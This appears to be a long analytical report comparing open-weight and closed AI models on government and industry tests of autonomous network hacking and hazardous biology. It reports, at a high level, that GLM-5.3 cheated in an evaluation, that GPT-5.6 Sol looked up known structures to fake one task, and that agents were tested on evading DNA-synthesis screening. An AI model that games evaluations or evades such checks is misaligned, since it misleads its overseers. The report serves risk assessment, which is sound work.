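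GLM-5.3's scores call for some caution. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular recorded successful multistage attacks by the model, but also caught it breaking instructions in a separate evaluation. A shortcut that exists only in a test environment can make a model look more capable than it is, though a real attacker wouldn't care about broken rules if the attack worked. Working attacks on actual Firefox releases are less open to this doubt than answers to set questions.

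Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by removing hacking data before it released the model's weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model still did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's cyber ranges.

### What a solved task costs

Open-weight models were much cheaper than the closed models they matched in AISI's tests. For each pair, AISI used developers' advertised prices to calculate the average cost of the short tasks that both models solved on every attempt.

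| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

GLM-5.2 cost about two-fifths as much as Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost about 1/45 as much as Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the actual costs may have been different.

A weaker model could make up for its failures by trying again if each attempt is cheap. If V4-Pro had a 10% chance of solving a harder task and each attempt cost $0.28, it would need ten attempts on average. Those would cost $2.80, less than a quarter of what Opus 4.5 cost for one easy task. The real cost would probably be higher, because harder tasks take more tokens and a failed attempt may use up the whole budget. AISI's figures cover only tasks that neither model ever failed, so they don't show what it costs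 to solve harder ones.

Low prices also don't help if a model can't do the task. In Lee and Brumley's tests, an average run cost $6.49 with GLM 5.1 and $203.93 with Mythos Preview, so an attacker could have bought about 31 runs of GLM 5.1 for the price of one Mythos run. But GLM 5.1 never got past the barrier around V8's memory, and nothing in the results suggests that a few dozen more attempts would have been enough.

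The savings shrink when the closed model is a small one. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini on seven tests from several fields, again counting only tasks that both models solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of the seven, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. This suggests that much of the 45-fold saving comes from the high price of Opus 4.5 rather than from V4-Pro's open weights.

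### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Both ExploitBench and the Firefox test start with a known flaw. Mythos Preview became famous partly because it could also find flaws. Anthropic reported in April that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

Within days, the security company AISLE questioned how exclusive this ability was. AISLE builds its own AI system for finding flaws, and its founder argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small or cheap models, many of them open-weight, code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

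The first flaw was a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort gave eight models the faulty function, with some explanation of where its input came from, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The models' results differed on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. The larger gpt-oss-120b worked out the full chain of errors and proposed a suitable fix. Kimi K2 got part of the way. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly, called the OpenBSD code safe.

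Fort's third test used a harmless piece of code that looked vulnerable. gpt-oss-20b got it right, but gpt-oss-120b and many larger closed models got it wrong. Fort calls this unevenness a "jagged" frontier, because the best model for one task can fail another that seems easier. But he first ran this test in May 2025, and by April 2026 Anthropic's newest models passed it.

Critics objected that AISLE had removed the hardest step, since Mythos Preview had to search through large codebases while the small models received the right passage. A LessWrong discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, compares Mythos Preview's task to finding a needle in a haystack and the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the small models received hints about what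 to look for.

Fort acknowledged both points in his article and called the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But he argued that a good scanning system can narrow down the code for them by dividing a program into small pieces and having a cheap model examine every one.

For that to work, the model must also recognise when code is safe, and most of the small models could not. Fort gave six models the corrected FreeBSD function three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers still reported a flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all three runs.

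At this error rate, a search would produce mostly false alarms. In a program with 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, a model that always spots the faulty one but also flags two-thirds of the others would raise 666 false alarms. The rate might be lower on ordinary code than on recently repaired functions, which still look a lot like faulty ones. A scanning system can also check the flagged functions automatically, for example by running the program to see whether it crashes, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

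In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, AISLE tested whether six models running inside its own scanner could detect known flaws, including the FreeBSD one, and ignore the repaired versions. AISLE found some small open-weight models surprisingly good at this, which supports Fort's view that a well-designed system can make up for some of a model's weaknesses.

Fort's evidence on building attacks is much weaker. The small models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and some suggested plausible approaches, but Fort gave them no tools and didn't test their ideas. None of them came up with the method Mythos Preview had used to fit a large attack through a small opening. Fort thinks this kind of invention probably separates Mythos Preview from the open-weight models he tested.

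## Can an open-weight model attack a whole network on its own?

By December 2026, an open-weight model could sometimes take over a small simulated company network without human help, even when the network had basic defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this in three of ten attempts on one of AISI's newer cyber ranges. It never broke into AISI's hardest range, where two closed OpenAI models succeeded in every run they finished.

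To attack a whole network, a model has to choose its own targets, keep track of what it has found on each machine, and use one break-in to prepare the next. Single hacking tasks can't test this ability because each one specifies the target in advance.

### One run of "The Last Ones"

A cyber range is a simulated network that experts fill with machines, services and flaws, arranged so that each successful step makes another possible. The range "The Last Ones" has roughly 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections of the network. An attacker must move from one subnet to the next to complete all 32 steps.

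The model starts with access to the network but, as The Decoder notes, without any login credentials. It works through a command line and can write and run its own programs. It first does reconnaissance to find out which machines and services it can reach. Then it looks for a flaw that will get it into one of those machines, and steals credentials that work on others. It uses them to spread through the network, which is called lateral movement. The model repeats these stages, and the attack is complete when it has taken over the whole network.

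The model gets no help during the attack. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), it gets feedback on whether it has completed the whole attack, but not when it completes a single step. AISI counts the completed steps afterwards and averages the count, usually over ten runs.

Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens. A language model rereads the record of its work every time it acts, and everything it rereads counts toward the budget. If the record is 100,000 tokens long, 1,000 actions use up the whole budget. The record would also outgrow what a model can read at once, so the testers' software replaces the older parts with a summary that the model writes. A long attack therefore depends partly on how well the model summarizes its work, since a model that leaves out a stolen password may have to find it again.

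### How far the models got

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on the same range, and later that month AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on it.

| Model | Access | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|
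| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | Closed, restricted | 22 |
| Most capable US models in July | Closed | 28.5 |

AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier for hacking even when it was new. Both open-weight models had compared better on AISI's short tasks.

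Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack once in ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps across all ten, so its nine failed runs must have averaged about 15. By the same calculation, Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18. The two models' failed runs ended only a few steps apart on average, so much of the difference in their overall averages comes from how often they completed the attack.

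One success shows that a model can carry out the attack, but not that it can do so reliably. UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had already completed it, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

At advertised prices, a full run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. Even at that low price, running V4-Pro many times might not make up for its weaker performance. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts were least useful on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment and builds on its earlier work. That comparison covered programming and mathematics rather than networks, but a network is also a persistent environment.

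### Three harder ranges

"The Last Ones" has no defensive software, and AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It has since built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had become the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three of them. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and was among the best closed models at the time, but Anthropic now has stronger ones.

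*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 used the same software and hacking tools, with no internet connection.

| Range | Planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Yes | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Yes | 1 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | No | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

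Doing Life is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and machines sign their network traffic so that an intruder can't easily forge it. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. AISI concluded that both could attack networks like this on their own and work around the antivirus software.

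In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network, where its only target is a vulnerable website that the builders deliberately exposed. The machines behind the website have security updates installed, and user accounts have fewer privileges. K3.1 Pro completed every step once. Mythos 5 never got past step 21, although the two models' average progress was similar.

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. AISI used the model as Moonshot released it, without a jailbreak or retraining, so any user could have got the same help. AISI had to test Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from that model than these results suggest.

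A successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42, within a budget of 200 million tokens per attempt. An attacker also pays for failed runs. If those cost the same as successful ones, each success would cost about $140 at a success rate of 3 in 10, and about $420 at 1 in 10. The true figures could be higher, because a failed run can continue until it uses up its token budget. Even so, these sums are much less than the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time.

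### Zero Energy

The third range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders did not deliberately leave a way in, and experts reviewed the design to make sure it had no known way in. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 put together a complete attack.

AISI reported on 1 December that OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 11 of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The median cost of a solution was about $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

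AISI had spent five months on the range and expected it to remain difficult for some time. To get in, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest risk category for hacking, "Critical". One criterion for that category is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. K3.1 Pro has not shown that ability on Zero Energy.

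A mistake in the set-up made the Astra runs easier than AISI intended. The models started with too much access to internal systems, roughly as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. They still had no credentials and had to find a route that nobody had planted.

It isn't clear whether K3.1 Pro failed on Zero Energy because the range has stronger defences than the Doing Life networks or because it lacks a planted route. AISI could find out by testing the model on a version of Zero Energy with the same defences and one deliberate weakness.

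### What ten attempts can show

K3.1 Pro had one more success than Mythos 5 on Doing Life, but chance could easily have produced that difference. Suppose a model has the same chance of success, p, on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. A 95% confidence interval is the range of values of p that fit the observed result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare.

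| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (K3.1 Pro, Doing Life) | 7% to 65% |
| 2 of 10 (Mythos 5, Doing Life) | 3% to 56% |
| 1 of 10 (K3.1 Pro, Doing Life Advanced) | 0.3% to 45% |
| 0 of 12 (K3.1 Pro, Zero Energy) | 0% to 26% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy) | 74% to 100% |

"Comparable" results therefore do not show that the models are equally capable. If Mythos 5's true success rate on Doing Life were 40% and K3.1 Pro's were only 20%, K3.1 Pro would still come out ahead in about one in ten comparisons of ten runs each. AISI acknowledges that it cannot rule out modest differences between the models.

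The average progress of 20 steps against 19 makes a large difference between the two models less likely, because the average also counts the failed runs. But two models that usually stop at the same difficult step will have similar averages, even if one of them would do much better beyond it.

Earlier results on "The Last Ones" varied in the same way. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Later that month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version may well have been better, particularly since it also completed a second range that the earlier one had not. But the rise from 3 to 6 successes on "The Last Ones" alone could be luck.

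Small samples are enough when the difference is large. The intervals for K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy are far from overlapping. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, the chance of a split as lopsided as 0 of 12 against 12 of 12 would be less than one in a million. The early head start in the Astra runs is a better reason to be cautious about this comparison than the number of runs.

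### Why a run stalls

The step count alone doesn't reveal whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill, lost track of its plan or needed more tokens.

The evidence is mixed on whether GLM-5.2 stalled in "The Last Ones" because of a specific technical obstacle or because it couldn't sustain the attack. On average, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. A model that was bad at planning would probably have wasted more effort early on, which points to a technical obstacle. But GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks at every difficulty level, which suggests that it had the skill and couldn't sustain the attack. The short tasks may not have covered what the next step required, though. AISI also gives the comparison on ranges less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

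Planning problems are common in other tests, and Irregular built its own benchmark of complete attack scenarios partly because of them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or deal with errors they caused.

The token budget matters most for the strongest models. AISI found that no model could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million limit, so its April result probably understated what it could do. GLM-5.2's progress had levelled off, so more tokens would probably have helped it less.

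Because the steps come in a fixed order, a model that gets stuck is also never tested on the later ones. AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", ends in an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network, so its failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

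Testers could find the cause of a stall by giving the model the difficult step as a separate task. If it fails that too, it probably lacks the skill. If it succeeds, it more likely stalled because it reached the step without the right information or a workable plan. Testers could also start the model just after the step and see how far it gets. AISI plans something similar for the next version of Zero Energy, which will have one starting point outside the network and another inside.

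How reassuring a failed run is depends on why the model failed. A person with some experience could do the planning and give the model one step at a time, so a model whose only weakness is planning is more dangerous than its score on a range suggests. If the model lacks technical skill, the person would have to supply expert knowledge or find another model that has it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by building on the progress another model had already made against a target. An attacker could therefore use a cheap open-weight model for the early steps and a stronger one only where the cheap one gets stuck.

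### What the ranges leave out

"The Last Ones" and both Doing Life ranges contain a planted route, so an attack is always possible and a model that keeps looking will find something. That isn't true of every real network, but many companies have accidental weaknesses of the same kind, and criminals can choose their victims. A success rate of 3 in 10 on a network with basic defences would be poor odds against one particular company but useful to someone who doesn't mind which company they break into.

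None of the four networks has a security team to investigate an attack or shut the intruder out, though antivirus software can block a program on a Doing Life machine and Zero Energy has automated security controls. A model also loses nothing by setting off alerts, however many. This favours noisy methods, such as trying one approach after another until something works, which might quickly give an attacker away in a monitored company.

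The newer ranges also have no cloud services, so they don't test attacks on the outside systems where many companies keep their data. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no real users. Thesis9 points out that this makes an attack easier because the model has less to search through, but also harder because there are fewer possible ways in. For example, the model can't trick an employee into giving up a password.

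Staying hidden seems to be harder for current models than moving through a network. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in all of the company's short network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it succeeded in only 52% of evasion challenges, about the same as Sol's 51%, and did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. If an attack had to avoid detection at three separate points, with a 52% chance each time, it would go unnoticed only about 14% of the time. AISI's ranges don't penalise a model for being caught, so K3.1 Pro's results on Doing Life are weak evidence of how it would do against a company that was watching for intruders.

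## How do open-weight models score on tests of hazardous biology?

By August 2025, an open-weight model could outscore expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. There is much less public evidence about the stronger open-weight models of 2026. Government institutes have reported in detail on how well those models hack, but hardly at all on whether their answers about hazardous biology are correct.

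### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published in April 2025. They developed it with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Its 322 multiple-choice questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, and about two-thirds depend on images.

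The questions cover methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows that a model can help fix a failing experiment, not that it has explained how to make a weapon. Someone working on a dangerous virus would need help with failing experiments as much as someone developing a vaccine.

Many VCT questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work, and the question writers tried to make sure that the answers weren't on the internet. Ho and Berg note that expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even though they could search online. OpenAI's o3, a closed model from April 2025, scored 43.8%. The test's developers also compared o3 with each expert on questions from that expert's speciality, and it outscored 94% of them.

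These scores look low partly because of the format. A question can have several correct answers, and the model must select all of them. Suppose a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It would get the whole question right about 44% of the time (0.85^5). An expert who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% (0.74^5). So a model can double the experts' score with a fairly modest advantage on each statement.

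### Scores of open-weight models from 2025

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives VCT scores for four open-weight models, including Meta's own small programming model, Code World Model. Meta used only the 101 VCT questions that don't need images. It also ran two other SecureBio tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that especially worry biosecurity experts, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers common laboratory techniques. WMDP-Bio, in the second column, is a public set of 1,273 questions about potentially hazardous biology, and is much more like an ordinary quiz than the SecureBio tests are.

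| Model | WMDP-Bio | VCT (text only) | HPCT | MBCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% | 48.1% | 47.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 25.7% | 33.2% | 38.5% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 23.8% | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| Human experts | Not given | 22.0% | 31.0% | 33.0% |

gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick are level on the quiz but 13 points apart on VCT, so someone who had only the quiz scores would miss a real difference between them. gpt-oss-120b is also the only one of the four that clearly beats the experts on VCT. The 95% confidence intervals are about 6 to 8 points either way, which puts the other three models within range of the expert score.

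The drop in scores from the quiz to VCT probably reflects the question format as well as tacit knowledge. Meta's own test of practical laboratory work has one set of questions with a single correct answer and another in which several answers may be correct. The four models scored 70 to 77% on the first set and 29 to 42% on the second. The two sets also contain different questions, but a gap that large suggests that format accounts for much of the drop from the quiz to VCT.

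Meta didn't retrain any of the models to remove refusals or make them better at biology, but it reports few refusals, so they probably didn't lower the scores much.

### When did an open-weight model match o3?

gpt-oss-120b's 40.7% looks close to o3's 43.8%, but o3 answered all 322 questions, including those with images. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made a fairer comparison at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss. They ran both models on four SecureBio tests: the text-only part of VCT, HPCT, MBCT and World-Class Biology (WCB), which asks for written answers on topics that only a handful of specialists know well. Averaged over the four, a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had trained further for biology did about as well as o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model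 from May 2025, when both could browse the web.

SecureBio also gave gpt-oss long design problems and agent tasks, and had experts question it directly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio's verdict was less favourable, with the retrained model remaining below o3 in overall reliability and depth. This is consistent with the average, because two models can know about the same amount while one makes more mistakes over a long piece of work.

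The best-supported date for an open-weight model matching o3 on question sets is therefore August 2025, about four months after o3's release. OpenAI trained the version that matched o3 in-house and never published it, although a skilled and well-funded group could have attempted similar training on the public weights.

The true date may be slightly earlier. Two open-weight models from July, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out too late for SecureBio's assessment, so OpenAI compared them with the retrained gpt-oss and found them competitive. But OpenAI used different tests, and even if Kimi K2 equals gpt-oss on one set of questions and gpt-oss equals o3 on another, Kimi K2 may still trail o3 on both.

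SecureBio's results don't show when an open-weight model first matched Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 refused more than half of the MBCT questions and over 90% of the HPCT questions. SecureBio corrects for refusals by scoring only the questions a model answers. Opus 4's corrected scores were higher on both tests than those of GPT-5.5, which was released almost a year later. Every open-weight model in the comparison scored below GPT-5.5, so none had matched Opus 4's corrected scores by April 2026.

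However, the corrected scores could be badly misleading. Suppose a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 7 right. Its corrected score is 70%, even if it would have gotten most of the other 90 wrong. A model that refuses whatever looks dangerous may answer mostly the easier questions. Opus 4's HPCT score is based on fewer than one question in ten.

### What is public about the models of 2026

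SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April 2026 and compared it with leading closed and open-weight models. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested, including the open-weight ones. Meta's results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model eight months older, give a rough idea of the gap on the two text-only tests. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on HPCT, compared with 48.1% for gpt-oss-120b, and 56.2% on MBCT, compared with 47.4%. Some of the difference may come from how the two organisations ran the tests.

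Stronger open-weight models have appeared since then, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. SecureBio now keeps a live public dashboard with scores for models from nine companies. It runs them all with the same settings, so their scores are easier to compare than figures from separate reports.

Government evaluations provide much less evidence. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently invented a procedure could score as well as one that gave the correct procedure. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with no separate category for hazardous biology. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only hacking.

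The hacking results can't reliably fill this gap. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, but it warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Long attacks on networks depend heavily on planning and tool use, while a biology question set depends more on what a model has read. Developers can also filter biology out of the training data without affecting the programming skills that hacking needs.

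CAISI's general science scores suggest that the gap might be smaller in biology than in hacking. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 73.5%, against 79.0% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, GPT-5.5's score was nearly twice GLM-5.2's. But olympiad problems test reasoning from principles, so they are weak evidence of whether a model knows why a cell culture died.

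bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test in which a molecular biologist graded several models' research reports on a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each got 85%, though Kimi K3 got 75% on a lower effort setting. Claude Opus 5 got 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's report cost 5 cents and Opus 5's cost $2.15. Because the test used one question and one judge, it shows little more than that open-weight models can write a competent literature review.

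The public record probably understates how much testing governments do. AISI's chemistry and biology team shares its findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that SecureBio has a biology research contract with CAISI and takes part in another to supply biology tests to the EU's AI Office. Governments have good reason to keep such results private, since an attacker could use a published ranking to choose which model to download. But outsiders then can't check official judgements about open-weight models in biology the way they can in hacking.

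### Agents that do design work

Question sets measure what a model knows. SecureBio has also built tests in which an agent has to produce something, such as a DNA design or a working program.

ABC-Bench gives an AI agent three tasks: designing DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, getting a sequence past the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median expert on all three. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores on the robot task. Models did worse on the screening task, for which they had no published method to follow.

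The experts were biologists with doctorates and at least two years of coding experience, but all three tasks involve programming, and the models outperformed them most consistently at that. The models' higher scores are therefore partly evidence that they write code well, and the screening task, where the experts came closest to the models, may be a better measure of biological skill. SecureBio also notes that some of the experts may not have been very motivated.

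SecureBio also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. A human assistant supplied photographs of the robot and passed on error messages, and the DNA assembled correctly in all three runs. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b does about as well as o4-mini on general and biology question sets. However, gpt-oss-120b can't read images, so it could not have worked from the photographs.

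The second test, ABLE, has nine tasks that follow a protein design project from the initial plan to the choice of the best candidates. The agent has to use specialised biological AI models. According to Mueller and Donoughe, agents in 2025 could use these tools effectively but were inconsistent at applying their knowledge over many steps.

SecureBio called GPT-5.5's results on both tests less conclusive than its question scores, mainly because the model often refused. OpenAI had turned off the biology filters around the model, but the model's refusal training remained. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at the screening task, and it refused most attempts on most ABLE tasks. SecureBio ran each ABLE task at least 20 times, so a 90% refusal rate could leave as few as two runs to measure the model's ability.

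GPT-5.5 also opened every run of the ABLE planning task with a refusal, but then often offered an "alternative" plan that met many of the original criteria. Including those runs makes the score a mix of ability and willingness, but discarding them removes evidence of what the model can do.

Testers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by removing the refusals themselves, but for a closed model they need the developer's help. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biology safeguards in autumn 2026, and it scored 69.8% on a harder version of the screening test. GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.8% under the same conditions, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

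### A government result that includes open-weight models

In October 2026 AISI and SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a biology test with scores for named open-weight models. It measures whether agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. Some developers keep a tool's code private to prevent misuse, but this does little good if an agent can recreate the tool from a published description.

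Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the original training data and either the paper's abstract or its full text, but no internet access. Muthupandiyan and colleagues scored the agent's copy of the tool as a percentage of the original's score on one measure. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full text.

| Agent | Access | Molecule design tool | ProteinMPNN |
|---|---|---|---|
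| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 100.7% | 109.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 99.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Open-weight | 99.9% | 76.7% |

ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given shape, separates the agents best. Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from the same month, and clearly worse than Opus 5. Kimi K3's three attempts ranged from 80.9% to 97.7%, so its small lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is not meaningful. An attempt at ProteinMPNN cost about $19 on average.

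No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100%, but only because it looked up known protein structures instead of building a tool that generates new ones. Kimi K3 scored zero in all three attempts with the abstract.

This is useful evidence that open-weight agents can do serious computational biology, but it does not directly test hazardous biology. The tools are ordinary research tools, and the work is largely machine-learning engineering. ProteinMPNN's code has also been public since 2022, so the agents may have remembered parts of it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate signs of this, which varied by agent. Memory is less of a concern for the molecule design tool, whose code is private, but all four agents scored about 100% on it, so those scores can't be used to rank them.

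### When most models beat the experts

As of late 2026, models routinely outscore virologists, which was still newsworthy in early 2025. Passing the expert score therefore no longer does much to distinguish one model from another. GPT-5.5 beat every expert who took VCT, so no later model can beat a larger share of them.

VCT scores still have room to rise. o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% a year later, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in November 2026. SecureBio also ran GPT-6.2 Astra on VCT-v2, a revised version whose answers are harder to guess from the way questions are written. It again scored about 61%, so such guessing probably doesn't explain the high result. Scores on quizzes like WMDP-Bio have less room to rise, because even the open-weight models of 2025 scored around 80% or more.

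VCT can therefore still show whether an open-weight model trails a closed one, but it has lost most of its value for ruling out danger. Even gpt-oss-120b scored nearly twice as high as the virologists, and no published research has established which score between 41% and 61%, if any, is the threshold at which a novice could succeed.

WCB is a harder question set meant to remain difficult as models improved, but GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist on it too except one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio has enlarged WCB from 70 questions to 96, so older and newer scores are not directly comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on WCB and MBCT but higher on VCT and HPCT, so which model looks more dangerous can depend on the choice of test.

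Mueller and Donoughe say it is an open question how scores translate into real-world risk. A model with o3's VCT score still gets more than half of the questions at least partly wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models from mid-2025, the generation that first outscored the virologists, often gave people incorrect laboratory advice.

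## Did older models help people do laboratory biology?

AI models from mid-2025 helped novices answer hard biology questions far more accurately, but did not clearly help them finish laboratory work. The best evidence comes from two February 2026 studies that used closed models of the same generation. Studies of older models, from early 2024, had found little or no benefit even on written plans.

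Unlike a question set, a trial with people tests whether they can ask a model the right questions, notice bad answers and then carry out the work. But the largest laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results did not appear until six months later. That August, OpenAI already had an in-house version of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b that matched o3, one of the trial's models, on question sets. Although the trial tested only closed models, it is a rough guide to what the open-weight models of late 2025 could do for a novice, and a much poorer guide to the stronger ones released in 2026.

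### The studies of early 2024

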